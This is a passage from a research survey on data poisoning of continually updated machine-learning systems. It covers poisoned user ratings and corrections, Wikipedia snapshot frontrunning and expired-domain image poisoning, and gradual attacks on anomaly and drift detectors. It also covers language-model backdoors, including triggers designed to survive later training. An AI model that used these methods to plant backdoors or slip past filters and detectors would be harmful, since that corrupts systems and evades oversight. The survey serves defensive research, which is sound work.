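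The attacker in this threat model has only an ordinary account, so they can write prompts and rate answers but can't edit the answers or access the training process. The researchers first tested whether two open models, each with 7 billion parameters, would produce a false statement when prompted to. Qwen did so 47% of the time and Zephyr 68%.

They then trained Zephyr on sets of 2,000 rated examples, 200 of them poisoned. The training method, KTO, learns from separate "good" and "bad" ratings. The table shows how often the trained model gave the attacker's preferred answer.

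| What the attacker planted | Multiple choice | Open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about an invented animal | 51% or 65%, up from 5% | Model kept its original answers |
| False financial news | 81%, up from 34% | Model kept its original answers |
| Insecure code | 53% | 60% |

The invented animal has two results because the attack worked better when the attacker's request also included the question the researchers later asked. In all three cases, the model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so an operator who checked only that score would have missed the attack.

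The multiple-choice results are weaker than they look, because each question had two options and a model that picked at random would choose the attacker's answer half the time. Scores of 51% and 53% could come from a model that has become equally likely to pick either option. In the open-ended test, which is closer to how people use a chatbot, the model did not produce the false facts or false news even when the researchers poisoned 40% of a 5,000-example set. In a preliminary test with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, it gave false answers 16% of the time. It was easier to make the model write insecure code, perhaps because it could already do so and only had to do it more often.

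A privileged attacker, who can write the answers as well as rate them, did far better, reaching 97% on multiple choice and 93% on open-ended questions. These figures are an upper bound for the method and don't describe what an ordinary user can do.

The number of poisoned ratings mattered more than their share of the data, which matches what Souly and colleagues found in pretraining. In the financial news test, 100 poisoned ratings mixed with 10,000 clean ones still produced a multiple-choice rate of 73%. The researchers suggest this happens because the poisoned ratings all push the model in one direction, while clean ratings on other subjects mostly push it in unrelated ones.

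The attack had a much smaller effect with DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, than with KTO. The effect with DPO was only about 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open-ended ones, though the researchers call the two methods' results comparable. They had no access to the safeguards that commercial chatbots may use.

Each experiment trained the model on one set of ratings and then tested it. No attacker looked at the updated model, revised the ratings and waited for another update. The results therefore show that attackers can poison a model through ordinary ratings, but not what they gain by adapting those ratings after each update.

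### Corrections to code over five updates

The experiments by Sun and colleagues come closer to a full loop. They built a code-completion system around CodeGen, a model with 350 million parameters, and updated it five times. Since real user feedback is rarely public, they simulated it with Python functions from open-source projects. The continual learning method mixed some old examples into each new batch and discouraged changes to important parameters.

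The attacker planted three backdoors. One made the model suggest an outdated, insecure encryption protocol, another made it display an advertisement for a rival software library, and the third made it suggest installing a package with a misspelled version of a real package's name. In the first experiment, the attacker poisoned only the fifth update. Nine poisoned samples out of about 85,000 made the backdoors work in 21% to 69% of tests.

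In the second experiment, the attacker poisoned the first update and left the next three clean. Sun and colleagues then tried both a clean and a poisoned fifth update. The table compares the two experiments, with success rates rounded to the nearest percent.

| Backdoor | Poisoned share | After update 1 | After update 3 | Update 5 clean | Update 5 poisoned again | Only update 5 poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
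| Insecure protocol | 0.01% | 79% | 0% | 0% | 67% | 69% |
| Insecure protocol | 0.1% | 99% | 69% | 3% | 97% | 95% |
| Insecure protocol | 1% | 100% | 99% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Advertisement | 0.01% | 22% | 0% | 0% | 19% | 21% |
| Advertisement | 0.1% | 91% | 1% | 0% | 95% | 94% |
| Advertisement | 1% | 100% | 84% | 31% | 99% | 100% |
| Misspelt package | 0.01% | 32% | 0% | 0% | 21% | 29% |
| Misspelt package | 0.1% | 99% | 10% | 0% | 76% | 94% |
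| Misspelt package | 1% | 100% | 99% | 92% | 100% | 99% |

Sun and colleagues conclude that the backdoors can't persist under continual learning unless the attacker keeps injecting poison. Their results at the two smaller doses fit that conclusion, but at 1%, two of the three backdoors still worked more than 90% of the time after four clean updates.

Poisoning again at update 5 restored the backdoors that had faded, but the earlier poison did not improve the final result. In seven of the nine cases, poisoning updates 1 and 5 gave almost the same final result as poisoning update 5 alone, and in the other two it gave a worse one. An attacker who cared only about the model after update 5 would have wasted the first batch, though attacking early did provide a working backdoor in the meantime.

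This experiment spans several updates, but the attacker doesn't adapt between them, because the researchers decided in advance to inject the same backdoor again at update 5. Only the earlier probing is adaptive, since it uses the result of one update to design the attack on the next. The researchers didn't compare attacks with and without probing, so it's uncertain how much the probing helped. It probably helped more against the system that rejected large changes than against the code-completion system, where the attacker learned mainly that code had to be free of syntax errors.

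Corrections appear to give attackers more power than ratings do, because the attacker writes the text the model trains on. However, the two sets of experiments used different models and goals, so their success rates aren't directly comparable. Sun and colleagues estimate that in a system where 100,000 users share data, about ten malicious accounts could supply a 0.01% dose of poisoned data if every account contributes equally.

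Filtering did little to stop these attacks. Sun and colleagues tested three existing detection methods at the 1% dose, where poison should be easiest to spot. Activation clustering caught 44% of the poisoned samples for the insecure-protocol backdoor but also flagged 45% of the clean samples, so it did no better than chance. The other two methods did only slightly better than chance on that backdoor.

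Sun and colleagues' other system responds to feedback without retraining its model. It stores users' corrections and, when someone asks for code, shows GPT-3.5 the four most relevant ones as examples. The system accepted 88 of 94 malicious corrections, and at least one of them appeared among the examples for 52% or 64% of test requests, depending on the search method. Yet the attack changed the final code in at most 9% of requests. An attacker who knew only that the system had accepted the corrections would greatly overestimate the damage.

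### Tay, Gmail and public malware scanners

People often cite Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016, as a case of poisoning by users. Within a day it was posting racist messages, and Microsoft took it offline. Harvard's *TayTweets with Trolls*, written a year later, states that Tay used people's replies to refine its conversational model. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour and talks about what went wrong* quotes a similar promise from Tay's website: "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets".

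Microsoft's own account was vaguer. Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability, but the company did not explain what the vulnerability was (The Next Web, 2016). According to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, a spokesperson said that users had abused Tay's "commenting skills". The same article reports that Tay first parroted users and later produced offensive messages of its own.

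Parroting requires no training. The later messages might have come from training on users' replies, from recent conversation in the model's input, or from its original training data, so these statements don't establish that the attackers changed any training data. Users may well have adapted, since they could see Tay's replies immediately and try something else, but this is an inference from how Twitter works.

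The evidence of intent is better for the Gmail campaigns mentioned earlier, because Bursztein was describing attacks on his own employer's filter. The false "not spam" reports were attempts to corrupt the filter's training data, but Bursztein doesn't say how many Google used in training or whether the filter got worse. Gmail also combined several classifiers with a system that tracks senders' reputations, so skewing one part might not have let more spam through.

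Bursztein describes a spammer who adapted to Gmail without changing its training data. The spammer noticed that when an email contained the same multipart attachment several times, Gmail displayed only the last one. They then filled an invisible attachment with the names of reputable websites to make the email look legitimate. Bursztein doesn't connect this attack to spammers' attempts to poison Gmail's training data, so his account doesn't show that spammers used what they learned about the product to improve their poisoning.

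The most detailed evidence of adaptation comes from malware. *Needles in a Haystack* (Graziano, Canali and colleagues, 2015) studied submissions to Anubis, a public sandbox that runs suspicious programs in isolation and reports what they do. The study searched for groups of nearly identical files uploaded within days of each other that neither Symantec nor the scanning service VirusTotal had seen before. In six years of data, it flagged 3,038 groups as probable cases of developers testing their own work. Antivirus labels identified 1,474 of these as malicious.

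In one case, an author uploaded three versions of a program in under fifteen minutes. The second version added a check for a delay typical of the sandbox and shut down if it found one. The third changed only the check's threshold. Graziano and colleagues inferred the author's purpose from the code and the timestamps, but the sequence is hard to explain in any other way.

This author adapted to a scanner, but there is no evidence that the uploads changed any model's training data. Anubis reported a program's behaviour and wasn't a classifier that learned from each upload. Uploaded files could still reach a classifier by another route. *Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026) describes how malware developers test early versions on public tools such as VirusTotal and revise them until nothing detects them. It also describes how experts usually keep malware classifiers current by labelling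 new samples and adding them to the training set. Those samples could include the developers' test files, though probably with correct labels. That would usually help the defender, but correctly labelled files can still do harm, as the dictionary emails that ruined SpamBayes did.

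## How attackers exploit a known collection and retraining schedule

An attacker who knows when an operator collects data can plan around that date without querying the deployed model. Wikipedia, for example, forbids crawlers from scraping the live site and instead publishes regular snapshots of the whole encyclopedia, which developers of language models download as training text. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, so a malicious edit made at a random moment will probably miss every snapshot. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack called frontrunning, in which the attacker edits an article just before the snapshot program copies it. The snapshot then keeps the malicious version even if an editor reverts the article ten minutes later.

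### Predicting when a snapshot reaches an article

English Wikipedia starts a snapshot on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs run in parallel, each copying its share of the articles in order of their ID numbers, and the job takes nearly a day. Wikimedia, which runs the site, publishes the start time, and the pace hardly changes from one snapshot to the next. An attacker can therefore estimate when the program will reach article i:

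tᵢ ≈ t₀ + (tᵢ,prev − t₀,prev)

Here t₀ is the time the current snapshot started, and the two "prev" terms are the times when the previous snapshot reached the article and when it started. If the previous snapshot started at midnight and reached an article at 7:20, the current one should reach that article about 7 hours and 20 minutes after starting.

Wikipedia publishes the time of every edit, but not the time it copies each article into a snapshot. An article was copied between its last edit that appears in the snapshot and its first edit that does not. Edits to neighbouring articles narrow this range, because each copying program works through its list of articles in order. With this method, Carlini and colleagues could place an edit within about an hour of the true copying time on average. About 32% of the reverted edits they examined had stayed up longer than that.

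The attacker has to edit early enough to make the snapshot but late enough that nobody reverts the edit first. With the best lead time, at least 6.5% of such edits would end up in the snapshot. This estimate is cautious about timing. It assumes the earliest possible copying time when checking whether an edit came too late, and the latest possible time when checking whether it had already been reverted. It also assumes only one attempt per article. However, it ignores rate limits and bans, and Carlini and colleagues chose the best lead time in hindsight. They made no edits themselves, for ethical reasons.

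The backdoor experiments on language models described earlier needed as few as 250 poisoned documents. At a success rate of 6.5%, getting 250 poisoned articles into one snapshot would take about 3,850 edits, which Wikipedia's administrators would probably notice. Smaller editions can be easier targets because their snapshots take less time and run at a steadier pace. Of 35 other languages, 22 were more vulnerable than English, and the estimated success rates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%.

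This attacker can return for every snapshot but doesn't learn anything from the model, like the spammer who sends a prepared batch every Monday.

### Changing images after the dataset lists them

Many large image datasets list the web addresses of images instead of storing the images themselves. LAION-400M, for example, has about 400 million addresses, each with a caption, and anyone who wants to train on it has to download the images from the original websites, perhaps years later. In split-view poisoning, the attacker changes an image after the dataset's maintainers have listed it, so people who download it receive something different from what the maintainers saw.

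The easiest way to do this is to buy an expired web domain. The list still points to the domain, so the new owner controls what every later visitor downloads. The attacker can't change the captions but can choose domains whose captions suit the attack. The attacker also doesn't have to predict when a download will happen, because the poisoned content can stay online.

Carlini and colleagues found that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, by spending $60 a year on expired domains. An attacker with $1,000 could have controlled 0.1% of the images in COYO-700M even on the day it was released, because collecting them had taken nearly a year and some of the domains hosting them had already expired.

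They also bought six expired domains from each of several datasets and logged the requests, without serving any images. Over six months, they counted more than 800 dataset downloads that they could have poisoned. To measure the effect of poisoning, they replaced images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image-and-text model on it. With 1,000 replacements for each target, or 0.00025% of the dataset, the model gave the attacker's label to the chosen picture for 60% of targets. A second attack, which made a safety filter flag harmless pictures as unsafe, worked for 90% of targets.

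The researchers looked for signs that someone had already done this to LAION-400M or to an older dataset, CC3M, and found no malicious cases.

### What the maintainers changed

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and any change to the file changes the hash. If a dataset lists the hash of each original image, the download program can discard any image that no longer matches. After a warning from Carlini and colleagues, the maintainers of six datasets, including LAION-400M and CC3M, added hashes. The researchers also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the most popular download program. Three large datasets released after the first version of their paper had no hashes.

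The check also discards images that have changed harmlessly. Of CC3M's 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, because websites resize and re-encode their pictures. A trainer who requires exact matches loses about two thirds of the dataset, which may be why LAION made the hashes optional.

Carlini and colleagues proposed two changes to Wikipedia's snapshots. The snapshot program could copy the articles in random order over 24 hours, so that an attacker would have to keep an edit in place all day to be sure of success. Since editors take 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism, Carlini and colleagues estimate that this would protect about 90% of articles from a single edit. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply the corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. On English Wikipedia,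 moving from a five-minute to a one-day window would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. The paper reports that Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness, but not whether Wikimedia adopted either change.

The security company Vectra AI's *Data poisoning* notes that joint guidance from several allied governments' agencies in May 2025 named both attacks.

### Moving the centre of normal traffic

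The attacks described so far each depend on a single round of data collection. When a model also selects its next training data, an attacker can use each update to prepare for the one after it.

The simplest example is a detector that protects a web server by learning what normal requests look like. It turns each request into a list of numbers x and keeps the average c of past requests, called the centroid. If x lies within a distance r of c, the detector accepts the request and adds it to the training data. Otherwise it raises an alarm. The attacker wants to send a harmful request that lies well outside this radius, so they first send harmless requests that move the centroid towards the harmful one.

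Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, compare two ways of updating the centroid. If the detector keeps all its data, the update is

c′ = (1 − 1/n)·c + (1/n)·x

where n is the number of points so far, including the new one. If it keeps a fixed number n, each new point replaces an old one:

c′ = c + (1/n)·(x − x_old)

In the easiest version to analyse, the detector subtracts the current centroid c instead of a particular old point. The best poisoned point then always lies exactly r from the centroid, in the direction of the harmful request. Each one moves the centroid by r/n, so the next can lie r/n further out and still be accepted. After i poisoned points, the centroid has moved i/n radii.

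If the detector keeps all its data, each new point can move the centroid less than the one before, and i poisoned points move it by at most ln(1 + i/n) radii in total. The table applies this bound to a detector that starts with n = 1,000 points, if the attacker supplies all the new traffic.

| Distance of the harmful request from the original centroid | Poisoned points needed if all data are kept | Poisoned points needed with a fixed window |
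|---|---|---|
| 2 radii | At least 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 3 radii | At least 6,389 | 2,000 |
| 6 radii | At least 147,413 | 5,000 |

Discarding a random old point gives the attacker the same progress, on average, as subtracting the centroid. Kloft and Laskov argue that discarding the oldest point, as a sliding window does, is no safer. They also tried discarding the old point most similar to the new one, which should keep the data varied. In simulations the centroid still moved at a steady rate, and with high-dimensional data it moved faster than under the simple rule.

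Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker always knows the current centroid, since someone who can intercept the server's traffic can train a copy of the detector. But under the simple rule, an attacker who fully controls the traffic doesn't need to keep watching it. The centroid moves exactly r/n each time, so an attacker who knows the starting centroid, r and n can calculate the whole sequence in advance.

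### A limit on the attacker's progress

Real servers also receive ordinary traffic, which pulls the centroid back. Suppose the attacker supplies a fraction ν of the new points, and the centroid has already moved D radii. A poisoned point moves it forward by 1/n radii, and an ordinary point moves it back by D/n on average. The two effects balance when ν = (1 − ν)·D, so the centroid's expected displacement can never exceed

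ν / (1 − ν)

An attacker who supplies 10% of the traffic can move the centroid by only 0.11 radii on average, no matter how long the attack lasts. To make the detector accept a request six radii away, they would need to supply more than 83% of it.

The proof assumes that the detector accepts all ordinary traffic throughout the attack, an assumption Kloft and Laskov call "rather artificial". Once the centroid has moved, some ordinary requests on the far side fall outside the radius. If the detector rejects them, they no longer pull the centroid back, but each rejection is a false alarm. Kloft and Laskov therefore also analyse an operator who stops the learning when false alarms become too frequent. They report that tests on real web traffic and real exploits confirmed their bounds were tight.

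### The boiling frog

Internet providers face a similar attack on a larger scale. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studied a detector that uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the main patterns in a network's traffic. The detector treats variation along these patterns as normal and raises an alarm when too much of the traffic doesn't fit them.

The attacker plans to flood one route through the network with a denial-of-service attack. In the weeks before, they send varying amounts of junk traffic, or "chaff", along that route. If the detector trains on enough of it, large swings on that route become part of the normal pattern, and the flood passes unnoticed. The detector retrains every week but rejects traffic that looks anomalous to the current model, so a large amount of chaff sent in the first week might never reach the training data. The "boiling frog" attacker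 therefore starts small and adds more each week, because each update makes the detector a little more tolerant of the next week's chaff.

The attacker multiplies the amount of chaff by a fixed factor g each week, so if the first week's chaff has size s, week k's has size s·gᵏ⁻¹. Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, tested growth factors of 1.01, 1.02, 1.05 and 1.15. By week 10, the chaff is 1.09 times its original size on the slowest schedule and 3.5 times on the fastest. Within a few weeks, the two faster schedules greatly increased the share of attacks the detector missed. The slower ones took many weeks to do the same but were harder to notice.

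In an early round of the team's experiments, the detector missed 4% of attacks after training on clean traffic. Chaff that increased traffic on the affected links by an average of 10% during one training period raised this to 24%. When the attacker instead increased the volume by 5% each week, the detector missed half of the attacks after three weeks. The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of starting small, because the second attacker also had more time. *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors*, a short paper on the same attack, describes the trade-off as adding much less traffic but running a moderately longer campaign.

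The attacker sets the growth factor in advance and doesn't need to see the detector's alarms, but does need to know roughly how often the detector is retrained. If the attacker increases the chaff every week but the provider retrains only once a month, the later batches reach a detector that has not yet been trained on the earlier ones.

### Retraining when the data seem to change

An operator can avoid a fixed timetable by retraining only after concept drift, a change in the incoming data. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with regular retraining and with no retraining, using four kinds of malware classifier on 20 combinations of malware families. Retraining only after drift was much more accurate than never retraining. It was slightly less accurate than regular retraining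 but required fewer new models.

One of the study's drift detectors learns the typical range of the data and tracks the ratio of unusual samples to ordinary ones. It works without correct labels, which operators often don't have for new malware. But that means an attacker could change the ratio just by submitting unusual files. If a batch of 1,000 files normally contains 100 unusual ones, the ratio is 0.11. Adding 50 more unusual files would raise it to 0.17, which might trigger retraining. The study had no attacker, so it did not test this.

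*Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) studies false drift. Many drift detectors work in two stages. After a warning, the system stores recent data and trains a replacement classifier on them, and if the change continues, the replacement takes over. An attacker who imitates a change when the data are stable can therefore make the system replace a good classifier with one trained partly on poison. During a real change, the attacker can slow the adaptation by adding data that contradict it. If the operator can label only a few examples, strange-looking poison can also use up the labelling budget, even when the experts recognise it as fake.

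Korycki and Krawczyk tested five standard drift detectors on 12 data streams of 1 million to 9.6 million points each. One attack gave random wrong labels to 5% to 25% of the points. The other inserted 10 to 100 artificial "concepts", each a group of 250 points that followed a consistent false pattern. With 100 concepts, the classifiers that relied on the standard detectors did worse than random guessing. Those concepts totaled only 25,000 points, or 0.3% to 2.5% of a stream, yet they did more damage than wrong labels on 25% of the data.

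This suggests that consistent poison is far more dangerous to these systems than scattered errors, but it doesn't show how much of the damage came from false alarms. Every system in the test used a drift detector, so the test offers no comparison with a system that retrained on a fixed schedule. The paper's robustness scores are hard to interpret because the formula defines a loss, while the text describes higher scores as better. The poison was random or computer-generated and did not respond to the detector, so an attacker who adapted to it might do more harm.

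### When more poison works less well

Drift detection can also determine which data the model trains on. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, attacked such a system. Its classifier labels each new program as malware or harmless, and its drift detector ranks programs by how much they differ from the training data. Human analysts inspect the 500 most unusual programs, and the most unusual programs also go into the next training set.

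The attacker takes harmless programs, adds a trigger that doesn't affect how they run, such as a particular pattern of unused space, and uploads them to a public collection. The programs are correctly labeled as harmless. Because the trigger makes them unusual, the drift detector selects them for training, and the new classifier learns to associate the trigger with harmless software. The attacker then adds the same trigger to malware. The malware must fool the classifier and look ordinary enough not to be among the 500 programs sent to the analysts.

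On Bodmas, a collection of Windows programs, 100 poisoned programs made the classifier accept between 87% and 100% of the malware with the trigger, depending on the trigger's design. But when the malware also had to get past the drift detector, adding more poisoned programs sometimes made the attack less successful.

Yang and colleagues attribute this to the detectors' autoencoder, a network that compresses each program into a short list of numbers and then tries to reconstruct the program from it. The detectors treat a program as ordinary if its compressed version is close to the centre of the harmless group. To reconstruct many poisoned programs correctly, the network has to keep their compressed versions apart. There is little room near the centre, so the network moves programs with the trigger further out, including the attacker's malware. In one test with a small autoencoder, the malware's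 average distance from the centre rose from 1.15 to 2.33 as the number of poisoned programs increased from 100 to 1,000. With a larger autoencoder on the same data, the distance fell slightly, from 0.63 to 0.59.

An attacker who can't see the drift detector could therefore spoil the attack by repeating it too often. However, Yang and colleagues tested only one round of retraining, and every program they added to the original training set was poisoned. In practice, genuine new programs would take some of those places.

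### What frequent updates cost the defender

Updating quickly keeps a model current but gives the attacker more chances to shift it. In the centroid detector, the window size n controls how fast the centroid follows both real changes in traffic and poisoned points. Suppose n is 1,000 and normal traffic changes permanently, but not by enough to set off alarms. The centroid covers 90% of the distance to the new average after about 2,300 points. An attacker with 10% of the traffic needs about 2,560 points to reach 90% of the maximum shift they can cause. A window of 10,000 makes both take ten times as long. The maximum shift stays at 0.11 radii, because it depends only on the attacker's share of the traffic. A larger window therefore gives the operator more time to notice the attack, while limiting each sender's share of the traffic reduces how far the attacker can shift the centroid.

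More frequent snapshots also give a Wikipedia attacker more attempts. If each attempt on an article had an independent 6.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried at all 24 snapshots in a year would succeed at least once about 80% of the time. Monthly snapshots would lower this only to 55%, and would leave the data weeks older. The chance of success varies between real articles, and a poisoned snapshot matters only if somebody trains on it. Holding each snapshot while moderators check it would delay the data by only a day.

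Delaying retraining does more harm in malware detection, because classifiers that never retrain soon become outdated. Retraining only after drift reduces the number of updates and removes the fixed schedule that an attacker could plan around. But if unverified uploads can trigger retraining, the attacker may be able to choose the date of the next update.

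## How long poison lasts when a model is updated or retrained

After an attack ends, its effects can remain in the model's parameters, in the stored data, or in both. In the averaging model from earlier, they remain in the parameters. With a learning rate of 0.1, one poisoned number that is off by 10 shifts the estimate by 1, and the shift is still about 0.12 after 20 clean updates. With a learning rate of 0.01, the same number shifts the estimate by only 0.1, but the shift is still about 0.08 after 20 clean updates. The shift summed over every step from the poisoned update onward is 10 in both cases, so a lower learning rate spreads the same total harm over a longer time.

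An attacker who keeps poisoning updates can replace the effect that wears off. Suppose a random 10% of updates contain a number that is off by 10. Each update then adds 0.1 to the expected shift and removes a tenth of the existing shift. These amounts balance when the expected shift reaches 1, where it stays until the attacker stops.

Under full-history retraining, new data dilute the poison. If 100 of the first 10,000 items are poisoned, their share falls from 1% to 0.1% when the dataset reaches 100,000 items. A sliding window that keeps only the three most recent refreshes drops the poisoned items by the fourth refresh. This also removes their effects, unless the operator starts training from the old parameters.

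In a plain average, the harm shrinks in step with the poisoned share. Something similar holds for a language model's general quality. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* compares poisoned models with clean ones trained in the same way, and measures how much worse they predict clean text. The damage Δ roughly follows a power law in the poisoned share ε:

Δ ≈ C·εᵃ

In a smooth model, the exponent a would normally be 2. The poison moves the parameters by an amount proportional to ε, and near the best setting, the damage grows with about the square of that movement. Diluting the poison tenfold would then cut the damage a hundredfold. The measured exponents were not whole numbers and changed with the model's size and training time, so it is hard to predict how much dilution reduces this kind of damage. Backdoors respond to dilution quite differently.

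### The number of poisoned documents

Souly and colleagues trained 72 language models to test whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training text matters more. With 250 poisoned documents, the gibberish backdoor described earlier worked about equally well at every model size, even though the documents' share of the training text was more than 20 times as large for the smallest model as for the largest. The backdoor failed with 100 documents. Because bigger models might learn more from each document, the researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the usual amount of text, which made little difference.

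They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset. They taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German after a trigger, using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. In all three, the backdoor passed 80% success with somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. A formula they fitted to the results puts the success rate at

(2/n)^(0.9^β)

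where n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. By this formula, an attacker facing 100,000 examples instead of 1,000 needs only about five more poisoned ones for the same success. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the same data.

An operator whose dataset grows from 10,000 to 100,000 items therefore shouldn't expect a backdoor to become ten times weaker. This is an extrapolation, because each of these tests was a single training run with the poison mixed in at random, and none involved refreshing a dataset several times.

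### When more clean data strengthens a backdoor

In some cases, diluting poisoned data with clean data makes a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. A copy of the original model fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on this mixture answered Michael in German 72% of the time and never answered other users in German.

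The additional training steps don't explain the change. Training on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for equally long still produced no German.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean lists resolve an ambiguity. Every poisoned example contains both the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name Michael), so the data don't show which of them goes with German. The model tends to link German to the task, which takes up most of each example, and so the name has no effect in ordinary conversation. Clean lists show the task without German, which leaves the name as the explanation. In a simple regression model of this process, the strength of the backdoor is

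L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constant a represents how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task, and c represents how strongly it resists linking the behaviour to the trigger. With the paper's illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean lists raises L to 0.76.

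The effect also occurs with poisons other than hidden signals in numbers. In one experiment, the poisoned answers were outdated bird names, and the planted behaviour was to respond like someone from the 19th century. Adding clean bird names raised the rate of such responses from 8% to 72% when the prompt contained the trigger. In another experiment, a small classifier learned to read digits with a white patch as sevens. Without clean examples of the digits the attacker had poisoned, it made this mistake on 10% of patched digits from other classes, compared with 61% when those examples were included.

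The clean data usually have to resemble the poison. The German answers disappeared when Clarke and colleagues replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions, and also when they removed the names from every example. When the poisoned share was very small, adding still more clean data weakened the backdoor again.

A growing dataset could easily meet these conditions, since later refreshes often add more data of the same kind without the trigger. A backdoor absent after one refresh might then appear after a later one. Clarke and colleagues did not test a series of refreshes, and their language models had only 4 and 8 billion parameters. But their results show that an operator can't establish that a batch is harmless by training on it alone.

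### What later clean training removes

An operator who uses a warm start trains on clean data after the poison instead of mixing the two. This weakens backdoors, but at very different speeds. In one test, Souly and colleagues gave the Pythia language model five batches of poison near the end of its training, then continued with clean text. The backdoor's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so each doubling of clean steps removed about the same number of percentage points. This is much slower than in the averaging model, where each clean update removes a fixed fraction of what is left.

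Clean fine-tuning weakened backdoors more. When Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the start of fine-tuning for Llama 3.1, an open 8-billion-parameter model, about 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the backdoor's success rate almost to zero. Training that contradicted the planted behaviour needed far fewer examples. In a GPT-3.5 Turbo model backdoored to switch to German, 100 German questions with English answers cut the success rate to below 30%. But an operator has to guess what the attacker planted before writing such examples.

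A high success rate straight after the attack is also a poor guide to how long a backdoor will last. Souly and colleagues planted the same backdoor using three mixtures of clean and poisoned data. All three versions reached nearly 100% success, but they faded at different speeds under the same clean training.

After initial training, developers usually put a language model through several more stages of training before releasing it. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor could survive all of these stages in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned 0.1% of the initial training text, then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The clean stages were supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning. They counted an attack as successful if the agent produced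 the attacker's command in at least one of 32 attempts at a prompt.

The most effective backdoor in the largest model, which has 4 billion parameters, succeeded on 92.0% of prompts after the first clean stage and 92.7% after the last. It reached only 13% in a model with 0.6 billion parameters. The trigger and the wording of the poison also mattered. A different trigger succeeded on 10.5% of prompts in the largest model, and the best trigger succeeded on only 3.2% when the poison was written in another style.

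When Hu and colleagues cut the poison for the weaker trigger from 0.1% of the text to 2,500 documents, the success rate fell from 20.0% to 1.4%, with one run at each amount. Souly and colleagues needed a tenth as many documents, but their backdoor only had to produce gibberish, and they measured it before any such later training. A few hundred documents may be enough to plant a simple backdoor but too few for a more complex one to survive until release.

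The evidence is also mixed on whether larger models retain poison better. In *Agentic Backdoors* they did, but *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports the opposite. Its poison made models favour one named entity over another. After supervised fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. The results may differ because fine-tuning acts differently on a general preference than on a response to a trigger, or because the two studies used different training data.

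An attacker who supplies the whole model can design the backdoor to survive later training. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents with two backdoors, an ordinary one that worked every time and a version designed to last. A simulated developer, unaware of either, then trained the models on clean programming tasks. The table shows how often each backdoor still worked.

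| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary, after supervised fine-tuning | Ordinary, after reinforcement learning | Designed to last, after supervised fine-tuning | Designed to last, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Supervised fine-tuning removed most of the ordinary backdoor, but reinforcement learning removed almost none of what remained. Each figure comes from 100 test inputs, so differences of one or two points mean little. In a second test with the trigger placed earlier in the task, the ordinary backdoor's success rate in the 30-billion-parameter model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. Zhan and colleagues don't know why it rose or whether it would rise again.

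### Methods against forgetting

Models that keep learning tend to lose old skills, and the methods operators use to preserve those skills can also preserve a backdoor. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in three small models that classified the sentiment of text as positive or negative. When the trigger appeared, the model refused to answer. The attacker had no access to the models after release and didn't know what training would follow.

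The researchers first fine-tuned each model on clean sentiment data, as a user might to remove a possible backdoor, and then on maths and programming tasks. The table compares a trigger optimised only to work at release with one also designed to survive later training.

| Model | Trigger | At release | After clean sentiment data | After maths and programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | Optimised for release | 100% | 91% | 15% |
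| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | Designed to last | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | Optimised for release | 100% | 4% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | Designed to last | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | Optimised for release | 100% | 77% | 29% |
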